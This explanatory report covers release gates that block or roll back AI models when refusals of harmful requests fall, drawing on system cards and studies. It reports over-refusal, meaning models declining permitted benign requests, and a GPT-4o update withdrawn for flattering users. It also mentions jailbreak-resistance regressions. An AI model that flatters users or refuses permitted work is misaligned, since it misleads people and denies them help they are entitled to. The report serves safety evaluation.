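# Blocking and Rolling Back AI Models When Refusals of Harmful Requests Fall

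## What is a release gate, and why can a new model refuse less than the old one?

A release gate is a check that a new version of an AI model must pass before its developer releases it. Gates can test accuracy, speed or cost, but this report covers gates that test refusals. The chat models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude decline some requests because their developers' policies disallow them, including requests for sexual content involving minors or for encouragement to self-harm. Developers replace these models often, sometimes within weeks, and the new model may decline fewer of those requests than the old one.

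A model that declined every request would get a perfect refusal score, but nobody would use it. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, therefore designed the index it announced in *Toward a safer future* (2026) to measure both how reliably a model refuses harmful requests and whether it still answers harmless ones. Declining a request that the policy allows is called over-refusal, and attempts to reduce it are one reason a new model may refuse fewer harmful requests than the old one.

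### How developers make an update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after the company withdrew a GPT-4o update for flattering users, describes in detail how OpenAI trains its models. Training starts with a pre-trained base model, a network that has learnt to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good responses written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. The relative weight given to each signal affects how the trained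 model responds.

An update usually combines several changes. OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately, then combines them into a single model, which it evaluates for launch. In the GPT-4o case, the changes included better use of user feedback, memory and fresh data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the model's flattery. Testing each change separately therefore does not replace testing the combined model.

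That merged model is the candidate. Developers compare it with a baseline, which is normally the version users have now. A baseline needs a date as well as a name, because two versions in use at the same time can share a name. In August 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), ChatGPT received a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol while the company's coding tool Codex stayed on the July version.

A harm category is a class of disallowed content that the developer scores separately. A regression is a worse score for the candidate than for the baseline on the same test. If a model with a regression passes the gate and reaches users, the developer may use a rollback, which returns them to an earlier version.

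Chipmaker NVIDIA publishes software that automates this kind of decision. NVIDIA's *Implementing Quality Gates* explains that the tool takes test results for a baseline and a candidate model, plus a policy file that lists the required tests and how far each score may fall. The tool then returns "go", "no-go" or "inconclusive". A missing result on a required test counts as a no-go, so a team cannot pass by skipping one. NVIDIA's examples are mathematics, coding and knowledge benchmarks, but the same method would work with harm categories. Each category would also need its own check, because a model can hold steady on one and get worse on another.

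### A stable average with a ten-point fall inside it

The figures in this table are invented. They show refusal rates, meaning the share of disallowed requests that each model declines.

| Harm category | Baseline | Candidate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | 98% | 88% | −10 |
| Self-harm | 90% | 93% | +3 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 91% | 93% | +2 |
| Hate and harassment | 92% | 95% | +3 |
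| Illegal goods | 89% | 91% | +2 |
| **Average** | **92%** | **92%** | **0** |

This candidate would pass a gate based on the category average, even though in the first category it fails to decline 12 requests in 100, six times as many as the baseline's 2. Pooling all the prompts can make such a fall even harder to detect, because small categories then count for less. If child-safety prompts made up 100 of 2,000, the same ten-point fall would lower the pooled score by only half a point.

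Something milder happened with a real model. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, the company scored GPT-5.3 Instant above GPT-5.1 Instant and below GPT-5.2 Instant on average across disallowed content. On disallowed sexual content, the new model did worse than both. Anyone who compared only its average with that of GPT-5.1 would have recorded an improvement. (The scores count responses free of disallowed content, which is close to a refusal rate but not the same thing.)

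### Why refusals fall

GPT-5.3 Instant may also illustrate the most common cause, which is an effort to reduce unnecessary refusals. Users had complained that its predecessor declined questions it could safely answer, and in *GPT-5.3 Instant* (2026) OpenAI promised far fewer "unnecessary refusals". The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant for smoother everyday conversations and better search* reported that promise alongside the weaker safety scores. The system card gives no cause for the regression, so the link is a guess.

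Training a model to answer harmless questions that look alarming may also make it refuse fewer harmful questions that look similar. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), training that makes a response more likely for one prompt also makes it more likely for related prompts, roughly in proportion to a mathematical measure of their similarity. The paper uses this to explain why safety training also makes models refuse harmless prompts that merely look toxic, with rejection rates above 20%. The same process should work in the other direction, but that is an inference from the mechanism, and the paper did not set out to test it.

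*OPIUM* (2026) reports measurements of the trade-off using a different technique. Researchers added a "refusal vector", a fixed push towards refusing, to a model's internal activity as it ran. On the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary vector cut the success rate of harmful requests from 32.5% to 14.1%, but it also cut full answers to harmless prompts from 56.3% to 38.4%. The researchers' refined method raised those answers to 61.3%, but harmful requests then succeeded 27.5% of the time, which erased nearly three-quarters of the safety gain. The refined version still did better than the unmodified model on both measures. The trade-off is real but not inevitable, so a developer who cuts needless refusals has some hope of keeping the necessary ones.

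A change to the mix of training rewards can do damage even when nobody is trying to change refusals. In the GPT-4o update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. An update can also improve one behaviour and worsen others, as a more recent case shows. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the 29 October version of GPT-6 Luna, the model in free ChatGPT, gave shorter and less flattering answers than the 7 October version. But it made more factual errors on all six of OpenAI's measures, and its score on a test of mental-health situations fell from 51.73 to 48.68. Neither case concerns lost refusals, but both are relevant because refusing is also a learned behaviour that depends on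 the same kind of training.

Developers sometimes change what a model refuses on purpose. *RefusalBench* (2026), a study of biological research prompts, found Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 statistically indistinguishable across 141 prompts, but found that Opus 4.7 refused more, including benign requests. The study attributes the increase to changes in safety policy and counts it as a loss of calibration. A policy change can also reduce refusals. If a developer decides to allow something it used to disallow, fewer refusals of it are the intended result, and a gate should not treat them as a regression. The gate should still grade both models under the same policy, because otherwise a change in the rules alone can change the score.

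Further training on harmless material is a less obvious cause. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) wrote 330 test instructions, thirty for each of eleven categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibited. They found that fine-tuning Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on datasets commonly used to make models more helpful reduced safety, though less than training on deliberately harmful examples did. They suggested that the models might be forgetting their earlier safety training, or that helpfulness and harmlessness are in tension. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) proposes a more specific account, in which harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism on the output side of the model that produces refusals. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a study of security in AI-written code, cites earlier work in which harmless fine-tuning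 weakened safety by different amounts in different categories.

Compression comes last, often after the main tests. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, which makes the model cheaper to run. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined 51 combinations of six small open models and quantization formats. In nine of them, text quality held steady or improved while refusals fell by 12 to 68 points. *Q-resafe* (2025) reports that every quantization technique it tested weakened safety.

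That last finding does not generalise. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small models with their 4-bit copies. One copy's rate of complying with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals) was 10.3 points lower than its original's. Another copy produced harmful content more often than its original, but only when Kaya forced it to begin with a compliant opening. The third showed no significant shift. All this evidence comes from small open models, so it gives no estimate for the largest commercial ones. It does support Kaya's advice to compare each compressed build with its original. A release gate should test the build that users will get.

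None of these causes makes decline the norm. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that, across 72 models, those released later tended to have fewer violations (a correlation of −0.61), though the improvement was less steady among Gemini and Qwen models. On agent tasks, *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) found fewer violations in five of nine successor models and more in four. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) records far fewer default refusals in updated GPT and Claude models but more in a newer Qwen, so an industry-wide trend gives little assurance about the next candidate.

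### The order of checks, and where a release can stop

Most of the sequence below comes from OpenAI's 2025 account. The right-hand column shows where a developer can still act, though some developers may not have a written rule for each point.

| Stage | What the developer does | Where a release can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluation | Runs the candidate on fixed or simulated conversations | **Stop before any user has it**, if a blocking test fails |
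| Expert testing | Has specialists use the candidate and try to break it | **Stop before any user has it**, on their judgement |
| Small live test | Gives the candidate to a small number of users | **End the test**; the other users never receive it |
| Staged rollout | Extends the candidate to more users in steps | **Halt the rollout** and return the users already moved |
| Monitoring | Watches behaviour in real use | Too late for a gate: repair the model or roll it back |

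Only some tests can block a release. OpenAI called its safety tests "blocking evaluations", and they dealt mostly with direct harms by a malicious user. It also tracked hallucination and deception, but mainly to follow progress. After the GPT-4o episode, it committed to letting such behaviour problems block a launch too, even based on expert judgement alone. Passing the tests does not by itself decide whether a model is released. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* quotes the company's description of its published safety evaluations as "one part" of its deployment decisions. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by the commentator thezvi, reports that red-team results for that Google model "satisfied required launch thresholds", which confirms that a gate exists but gives no figure for it.

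The live test is particularly weak at detecting lost refusals. OpenAI's version used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and patterns of use. Someone who asks for disallowed content and gets it has no reason to press thumbs-down. A live test can only catch lost refusals if the developer examines the responses for safety, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3 Instant. Offline tests of that model showed a regression on self-harm, but the online review found no increase in undesirable responses. OpenAI said it would keep monitoring after launch to investigate the disparity.

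Rollouts vary in how much time they leave to reconsider a release. OpenAI completed the GPT-4o update in about a day but chose a phased release for GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model.

Some of the points at which a model can be stopped have since moved earlier. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited use by the company's own staff exposed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access and built new tests based on those failures. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed one safety review to move from research to internal use and another before public release.

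### Refusal gates and capability thresholds

Many of the thresholds in system cards concern whether a model can help cause severe harm, rather than how often it refuses harmful requests. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets levels called High and Critical for fields such as cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical in cybersecurity because, in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. Anthropic has comparable thresholds, and thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached its second biology threshold, CB-2.

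When a model's score rises past a capability threshold, developers usually strengthen safeguards, narrow access, or both. A refusal gate applies when a score falls, and developers respond by holding the candidate back or repairing it. A weak model that answered every disallowed request would pass the capability check but fail the refusal gate, while a very capable model that refused those requests could fail the capability check but pass the refusal gate.

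Once a model is dangerously capable, developers rely on refusals as one of their safeguards. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates both models Critical for cybersecurity. According to the card, OpenAI saw regressions in the models' resistance to jailbreaks and then adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. By thezvi's reading, the adjustment restored only part of the lost resistance.

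## How is refusal measured in each harm category?

A gate compares scores, so a developer first has to score each model's behaviour in every harm category. This requires a written policy, a set of prompts, the model's responses, a grader and a way to check the grader. A mistake in any part of this process can look like a change in the model.

### From policy to score

The policy defines what a category covers, and the definition can depend on who is asking. OpenAI sets stricter limits on topics such as sexual content and eating disorders for users it believes are under 18, so an answer acceptable for an adult may fail for a teenager. In August 2026, OpenAI began publishing separate scores for six teen categories.

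The developer then collects prompts that should trigger the policy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a set that spans 16 policy areas and seven languages. Testing in several languages can reveal a decline that other tests miss. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reports that the model did 0.4 percentage points better than its predecessor on an automated text-safety test but 5.4 points worse on the multilingual version.

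Next, the model answers each prompt, and its settings can affect the results. OpenAI ran its August safety tests of GPT-5.6 at the lowest reasoning settings available to users, because most use happens at those settings. OpenAI says reasoning helps its models follow safety policies, so a test at high effort could make a model look safer than it is at the low effort most people use.

A second language model usually checks whether each response breaks the policy, as in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The score is the share of responses that pass.

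Graders make mistakes, and false alarms can outnumber real violations when violations are rare. In an invented example, 20 of a baseline model's 1,000 responses break the policy. The grader catches 18 of them but also flags 3% of the 980 acceptable responses, or about 29, so it reports 47 violations and a score of 95.3%. The true score is 98%. If the candidate model has 40 real violations, the same grader reports about 65, for a score of 93.5%. The measured drop is 1.8 points, and the real drop is 2. A mediocre grader can still support a fair comparison if its error rates are about the same for both models.

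GPT-5.5's lower score on hate may not mean that it complied with more harmful requests. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), it scored 0.868, against 0.943 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI investigated and traced the low score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, which its policies permit. GPT-5.5 may have done more of this translation than its predecessor and been marked down for permitted help, but the card doesn't explain why the two models' scores differ. OpenAI left the score in its table and marked it with an asterisk.

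Human review can catch such errors, but only in the responses people read. Google DeepMind reviewed the responses that its automated tests had flagged for Gemini 3.8 Flash and found that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or "not egregious". A review of only flagged responses can find false alarms but not harmful answers that the grader passed, so its corrections can only make the model look safer. Reviewing a sample of the passed responses as well would remove that bias.

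Anthropic had policy experts read transcripts in each domain. They noticed that the model sometimes loosened a limit it had set earlier in a conversation, which a percentage alone would not show.

A developer can also test a grader directly. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes such a test of a model that classifies text against written policies. OpenAI gave the model several policies at once and checked whether it classified each text correctly under all of them.

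### Refusal rate and not_unsafe

The simplest measure is the refusal rate. For its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), xAI gave Grok single-turn requests that violate the company's policy and had a separate model judge whether Grok assisted with or refused each one.

OpenAI's main metric for most of 2026 was not_unsafe, the share of responses that contain nothing its policy disallows. This includes refusals and safe partial answers, such as general safety information that leaves out the dangerous part of what the user wanted. Anthropic's similar "harmless response rate" counts responses that did not facilitate the requested harm. By September, the main metric in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had become "safe completion rate", which covers the model's actions as well as its words. An agent that can operate other software could do harm without writing anything disallowed.

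The following invented example shows how far the two measures can diverge. Each model receives the same 100 disallowed requests.

| Response | Baseline | Candidate | Counts as a refusal? | Passes not_unsafe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines and adds nothing harmful | 90 | 80 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives a safe partial answer | 4 | 17 | No | Yes |
| Declines, then adds harmful detail | 2 | 1 | Yes, if the grader looks only for a refusal | No |
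| Complies | 4 | 2 | No | No |
| **Refusal rate** | **92%** | **81%** | | |
| **not_unsafe** | **94%** | **97%** | | |

The candidate model's refusal rate falls by 11 percentage points, but the model gives half as many harmful responses, so a gate based on refusal rate would block the safer model.

Anthropic found behavior like that in the third row when it tested Fable 5.1 on prompts about illegal substances. The model tended to refuse the explicit request and then continue into related operational detail. A grader that looked only for a refusal could have passed these responses. Many of them also discouraged drug use, but Anthropic flagged them because it grades conservatively to expose more kinds of failure.

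not_unsafe has blind spots of its own. It gives a mild breach and a grave one the same weight, and it ignores whether an answer was any use. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi objects that OpenAI's mental-health tests ask only whether the model violated the policy, when the more important question is whether the response helps or harms the user. A curt refusal to someone in distress could pass. So could a response that points them to a helpline, and the score would not distinguish the two.

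For a gate's verdict, not_unsafe is a better basis than the refusal rate because it tracks the harm the policy is meant to prevent. The refusal rate is still worth recording, because if it falls while not_unsafe holds steady, the model is giving more partial answers, and someone should read a sample to check that the grader was right to pass them.

### Hard cases, ordinary traffic and simulated users

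The choice of prompts affects a score at least as much as the choice of metric. Older test sets mostly contain requests that current models almost always handle well. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on an earlier Anthropic model, reports a harmless rate of 99.78% for that model and describes the test as saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish good models from better ones. A saturated test can still detect a collapse in refusals, but it is poor at detecting a modest decline because the easy prompts may be the last ones a model stops refusing.

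OpenAI responded to saturation with its Production Benchmarks, a set of conversations modelled on difficult examples from real use. It built them around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. Scores are therefore lower, which leaves room to see differences between models, but they do not estimate how often users encounter disallowed content.

Building a test from past failures also biases the comparison against the older model, because the prompts were chosen for having defeated models like it. A new model may look better only because it fails on different prompts. OpenAI acknowledges a version of this in its jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra, where it expected earlier models to score lower because the prompts were designed to defeat them. This bias is a problem for a release gate because it can hide a regression on requests that the older model handled properly.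 Adding prompts that the older model passed would help correct it.

A developer needs ordinary conversations to estimate what users will see. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI took recent conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking, removed identifying details, and had the new model write a new final response for each. An automated system then labelled the results. OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of conversation turns would be marked as potentially violating its harassment policy. On the Production Benchmarks, 17.8% of the same model's responses in the harassment category failed. These figures are compatible because most conversations have nothing to do with harassment, while the benchmark consists of hard cases.

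OpenAI calls this method experimental. Usage changes over time, and recreating the original context of a conversation is difficult. The earlier messages also come from conversations with the old model, and people might have written something different to the new one. Regenerated GPT-5.4 responses produced different rates from GPT-5.4's real traffic, so OpenAI could observe some of the bias directly. Still, in previous research the method predicted whether true rates would rise very significantly.

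Rare harms are also hard to measure. At a rate of 0.056%, a sample of 100,000 turns yields about 56 flagged responses, and a category a hundred times rarer would probably yield one or none. A gate that relied only on ordinary traffic could miss a serious regression in a rare category.

None of these methods detects a model that gradually gives in over a conversation. In a fixed conversation, the user's messages stay the same whatever the model writes. OpenAI therefore added dynamic simulations for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, in which a simulated user responds to the model. It grades every message the model sends in these simulations, but only the final response in its standard tests.

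Anthropic's multi-turn tests follow a similar design. Policy experts describe a user's persona, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. For its new test of influence operations, Anthropic wrote sixteen scenarios and generated ten conversations from each.

The two companies count failures differently, however. OpenAI reports the share of *messages* that comply with its policy, while Anthropic reports the share of *conversations* in which the model behaved appropriately throughout. If 95% of a model's messages were acceptable and failures were independent, only about 60% of ten-message conversations would have no failures (0.95^10). Real failures probably cluster in the same conversations, which would leave more conversations without any, but the gap between the two measures would still be large.

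Simulation also makes it harder to compare two models. After the first exchange, the candidate and the baseline may receive different messages, so their scores may differ partly by chance. Running each scenario several times reduces this noise.

### Testing without the safeguards

ChatGPT has system-level safeguards, such as filters on inputs and outputs, that can stop a harmful response from reaching users even when the model fails to refuse. OpenAI runs its main disallowed-content tests without those safeguards, to ensure that the model's "underlying behavior meets our safety bar".

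Testing a model without its output filter gives earlier warning that a candidate is weaker than the baseline. If the filter catches nine in ten harmful responses, a candidate that produces twice as many as the baseline might raise the number reaching users from 2 to 4 in 1,000, which a small test could easily miss. Without the filter, the number would rise from 20 to 40 in 1,000. The unfiltered result still applies if the filter later fails or someone changes it. However, it overstates how many harmful responses users of the finished product will encounter.

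Refusal scores can depend heavily on the configuration tested, as Anthropic's results show. Anthropic tests the model through its API, the interface that software developers use, without a system prompt (standing instructions that a product gives the model), and again on claude.ai with that product's system prompt. Neither test includes the additional safeguards that Anthropic applies in production. On harmful single-turn requests, Fable 5.1 scored lower than Claude Opus 5 through the API (94.67% versus 96.34%) but higher on claude.ai (99.53% versus 98.54%). A gate that used only the API test would have recorded a regression, even though the claude.ai test showed an improvement. Since people use the model in both ways, a developer has good reason to test both.

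OpenAI made an exception for teenagers by assessing GPT-6 Astra's under-18 performance with its protections for that age group in place. The score is therefore closer to what a teenager would experience, but it is a weaker measure of the model alone.

### Scores in the 2026 cards

Anthropic publishes the most informative numbers of the three companies because it gives error margins and reports harmful and benign requests side by side. These are the results for Claude Fable 5.1.

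| Test | All policy areas | Child safety | Suicide and self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses, API | 94.67% (± 0.73) | 99.90% (± 0.15) | 99.30% (± 0.34) |
| Harmless responses, claude.ai | 99.53% (± 0.08) | 99.98% (± 0.05) | 100% |
| Benign requests refused, API | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Benign requests refused, claude.ai | 0.34% (± 0.06) | 0.17% (± 0.17) | 0.45% (± 0.34) |
| Appropriate conversations, API | no combined figure | 84% (± 6) | 60% (± 14) |
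| Appropriate conversations, claude.ai | no combined figure | 100% | 94% (± 7) |

The single-turn results for self-harm look almost perfect, but through the API the model behaved appropriately from start to finish in only 60% of the simulated conversations. The margin of error is 14 points, so a substantial regression could go undetected. Anthropic warns against comparing multi-turn scores between categories, because each category has its own grading rubric. A score can be fairly compared with another model's score in the same category.

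OpenAI's August card gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score in each of eight categories, from 0.765 for gore to 0.997 for nonviolent illicit behaviour. The text states which differences from the previous model are statistically significant, but the table doesn't include error margins or the number of prompts in each category. The extremism set may contain 53 prompts, because all six models in the table score 0.906, 0.925 or 0.943 on it, which match 48, 49 and 50 passes out of 53. A larger set could produce the same values. If it does contain 53 prompts, a single response changes the score by almost two percentage points.

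Google's model card for Gemini 3.8 Flash doesn't break down its automated results by harm category. The results table gives only changes from Gemini 3.7 Flash, not absolute scores, so the 5.4-point deterioration in multilingual safety could be a rise in violations from 1% to 6.4% or from 20% to 25.4%. Google says multilingual safety "regressed slightly".

### Over-refusal

A gate that checks only harmful requests would reward needless refusals. People who ask about medicines, sexual health or their own history of abuse would then lose useful answers, and the gate would not detect this loss.

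The remedy is to pair each set of harmful prompts with a benign set on the same subjects. Anthropic's benign prompts cover the same 16 policy areas and seven languages as its harmful ones, but concern sensitive matters the model should discuss. The over-refusal rate is the share of these benign prompts that the model declines. A gate can then block any candidate model that gets meaningfully worse on either set.

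Anthropic tested four models both through the API and on claude.ai. The claude.ai system prompt made all four respond more safely to harmful requests but refuse benign ones more often. Fable 5.1 refused none of the benign prompts through the API and 0.34% on claude.ai, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused 0.59% through the API and 1.54% on claude.ai.

Refusing even a small percentage of benign requests can affect many people, because benign requests are likely to be far more numerous than harmful ones. If a service received a million sensitive but permitted requests and 10,000 harmful ones, and Fable 5.1's test results applied exactly, adding the system prompt would prevent about 486 harmful responses and cause 3,400 needless refusals. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the category. Most people would accept it to prevent instructions on building a weapon, but fewer would to prevent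 mild profanity.

Each category should also have an over-refusal score, since over-refusals can concentrate in a few subjects. According to *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of benign requests, mainly ones about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking, up from 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A commercial model can also improve on both measures, as the small model in *OPIUM* did. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 while refusing fewer harmless ones. It calls this a Pareto improvement, meaning a gain on one measure without a loss on the other. Gemini 3.8 Flash got worse on both, as its unjustified refusals rose by 1.1 points and its multilingual safety declined. A developer that saw only the extra refusals might have assumed the model had become more cautious.

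A test of benign requests becomes saturated when a model refuses none of them, as happened with Fable 5.1 through the API. The test can then no longer measure improvement, and it may contain too few difficult cases, which are requests whose purpose is unclear. Anthropic has a separate set of ambiguous prompts for these cases, but neither of its headline rates covers them. Counting refusals also misses answers that comply grudgingly, so OpenAI checked Astra's answers for excessive or judgmental caveats as well.

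### Comparing scores from different cards

OpenAI cautions against looking for a decline by charting each model's published score, because its policies, graders and test data change over time. The scores it published for GPT-5.3 Instant, first in the model's original card in March 2026 and again as a comparison in August, show how large the effect of these changes can be.

| Category, as named in August | March card | August card | Difference |
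|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.926 | 0.901 | −0.025 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.921 | 0.934 | +0.013 |
| Extremism | 0.981 | 0.943 | −0.038 |
| Hate | 0.868 | 1.000 | +0.132 |
| Self-harm | 0.895 | 0.846 | −0.049 |
| Gore | 0.781 | 0.812 | +0.031 |
| Sexual content | 0.866 | 0.888 | +0.022 |

The model may have changed a little, since OpenAI takes comparison scores from the latest version of each earlier model. The tests may have changed too, and the cards do not separate the two causes. The choice of baseline score can determine whether a model appears to have improved or declined. GPT-5.6 Sol's August score of 0.982 on hate is 11.4 points above GPT-5.3 Instant's March score but 1.8 points below that model's August score.

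The categories also change. "Graphic violence or physical injury" in the March table became "gore" in August, and the two may not cover exactly the same material. The August table also dropped the row for biology and added one for sexual content involving minors. In October 2025, OpenAI scored self-harm instructions separately from expressions of intent, but its 2026 cards give a single standard self-harm score. Merging categories, like averaging them, can hide a decline in one of them.

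Anthropic has also changed its tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 introduced harder safeguard tests, and the company later updated its tracking and surveillance tests for Claude Sonnet 5. For Fable 5.1, it replaced its influence-operations test and began grading partial help towards a harmful outcome as harmful. The drop from Opus 4.5's 99.78% to Fable 5.1's 94.67% therefore does not establish a five-point decline in safety. Google also warns that its latest results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards.

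For a gate, the developer should rerun the baseline model whenever the test changes. The baseline and the new model should face the same prompts, settings, policy and grader, and the developer should keep the individual responses so that it can grade them again later. OpenAI did part of this in October 2025, when it created tests for emotional reliance and mental health and also ran them on the August version of GPT-5, which gave it a baseline for the new scores. Freezing the test for years would also make scores comparable, but models would eventually saturate it, and developers might train on prompts that resemble it.

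## Why do child-safety categories get stricter rules?

Developers use "child safety" to mean both preventing sexual content about minors and protecting users who are minors. A model should refuse to produce sexual content about minors whatever the user's age or stated purpose. Protecting young users may mean giving them different answers than adults get on subjects such as dieting or alcohol. The case for an unusually strict release gate is strong for sexual content about minors and much weaker for the protection of young users.

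### Two meanings of one term

The main table of disallowed content in OpenAI's August 2026 card for GPT-5.6 has a "sexual/minors" row, which applies to all users. Separate under-18 evaluations test the stricter rules for users who OpenAI believes are minors.

The child-safety categories cover self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content, graphic violence, emotional reliance on the chatbot, and a combined category for dangerous challenges and access to age-restricted goods and services. For teenagers, OpenAI gives the model additional safety training not to engage in romantic roleplay or offer itself as a substitute for real relationships. If a teenager shows signs of needing support, the model should encourage them to contact a parent, teacher, counsellor or other trusted person. OpenAI drew the test cases from difficult real conversations and included adversarial cases.

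Both tables have a row about sex, but they measure different things. In the under-18 table, "sexual content" means content unsuitable for a teenage user, some of which would be allowed for an adult. The "sexual/minors" row covers sexual content about minors, whoever asks for it. A developer should therefore keep the two scores separate.

| | Sexual content about minors | Protection of users who are minors |
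|---|---|---|
| Whom the rule covers | Every user | Users the developer believes are under 18 |
| Subjects | Sexualised depictions of minors | Self-harm, eating disorders, romantic roleplay, age-restricted goods |
| Good response | A refusal, sometimes with a pointer to help | Often an answer suited to the user's age |
| How protection fails | The model complies | The model gives an unsuitable answer, or the system takes a teenager for an adult |

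The system can mistake a fifteen-year-old for an adult. It then applies the adult rules, even if the model is well trained and scores well on the teen tests.

### The case for a stricter gate

A single failure can do severe harm. Thorn (2024), a nonprofit that works to prevent child sexual abuse, describes how offenders use generative AI to turn ordinary photographs of children into abuse images, to groom and blackmail more children, and to get advice on committing abuse and hiding it. Synthetic images also slow police searches for real children in danger. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says these images often show real children, including children the offender knows and existing victims of abuse.

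The amount of this material is growing fast. According to the factsheet, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material online, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The factsheet gives this as a 26,385% increase, which implies about 13 videos the year before. IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* reports that the charity's analysts assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. The research institute Childlight found a similar surge in reports of AI-related exploitation, though its researcher Debi Fry cautioned that better detection might explain part of it.

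These figures are weak evidence of how much abuse material a chatbot's refusals prevent. They count images and videos, which offenders can make by running open models that no release gate at OpenAI or Anthropic controls. Portnoff and Simpson (2025) note in *Safety by Design* that Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator, was the most popular base model among offenders on the dark web in November 2024. For a text model, the argument from severity has to rest on the harm one bad response could cause, for example by giving advice that helps someone abuse a child.

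Another reason is legal. Much of the hateful or violent writing that developers disallow is legal, so a developer can decide how many failures to tolerate. But making or possessing sexual images of children is a crime in the UK, even if AI generated them. In Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, the lawyer Vicky Lankester explains that if an image appears to be a photograph, it doesn't matter whether a real child was photographed. A rule that lets a new image model fail slightly more often than the old one would therefore allow more crimes. The argument is weaker for text, since many of these laws cover only images.

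Strict gates usually make a model refuse some legitimate requests. If a developer demands more refusals about hacking, for example, the model will turn away some security researchers. But no comparable group needs a model to produce sexual content about children, so there is no legitimate use to weigh against the harm. A strict gate may still lead the model to refuse permitted questions about related subjects, but Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5.1 suggest that this can be rare, since the model handled almost all harmful child-safety requests safely and refused hardly any benign ones.

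### What a strict gate must still let through

Many people have good reasons to discuss child sexual abuse. Parents want to recognise grooming, clinicians treat victims and offenders, survivors look for support, and some offenders want help to stop. UA.News' *Britain bans possession of some extreme pornography*, which summarises a report in The Guardian, mentions Stop It Now, a helpline for people trying to stop viewing child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A model that refused every request on the subject would fail all of these people, and it might turn away a child trying to tell someone about abuse for the first time.

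A bare refusal may not be the best response to a harmful request. Anthropic told Portnoff and Simpson that it trains Claude to give prevention messages when it detects a possible attempt to obtain CSAM. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a summary published alongside their report, says that users of the participating companies' products saw millions of these messages in a year. Neither the refusal rate nor not_unsafe records whether a refusal included one. An update could therefore remove the messages without changing either score, so a developer that wants to keep them has to test for them separately.

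Teenagers have ordinary reasons to ask about sex, food and self-harm, so the argument that nobody has a legitimate need for the content mostly fails when the user is a minor. A refusal may also leave a teenager in distress with no other source of help. A gate for these subjects should therefore test whether the answer suits someone of the user's age.

### How models treat young users

KORA, a public benchmark of child safety, is meant to measure the quality of such answers. It covers 25 risks in eight categories and three age groups (7 to 9, 10 to 12 and 13 to 17). According to KORA, the youngest children tend to trust authority and may rely too heavily on an AI's guidance, while teenagers are more likely to state a problem openly, but the problem may involve identity and social pressure.

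For each risk, software drafts a short outline and expands it into a detailed scenario. KORA then has a simulated child talk to the model under test for three turns, and another language model grades the result as failing, adequate or exemplary.

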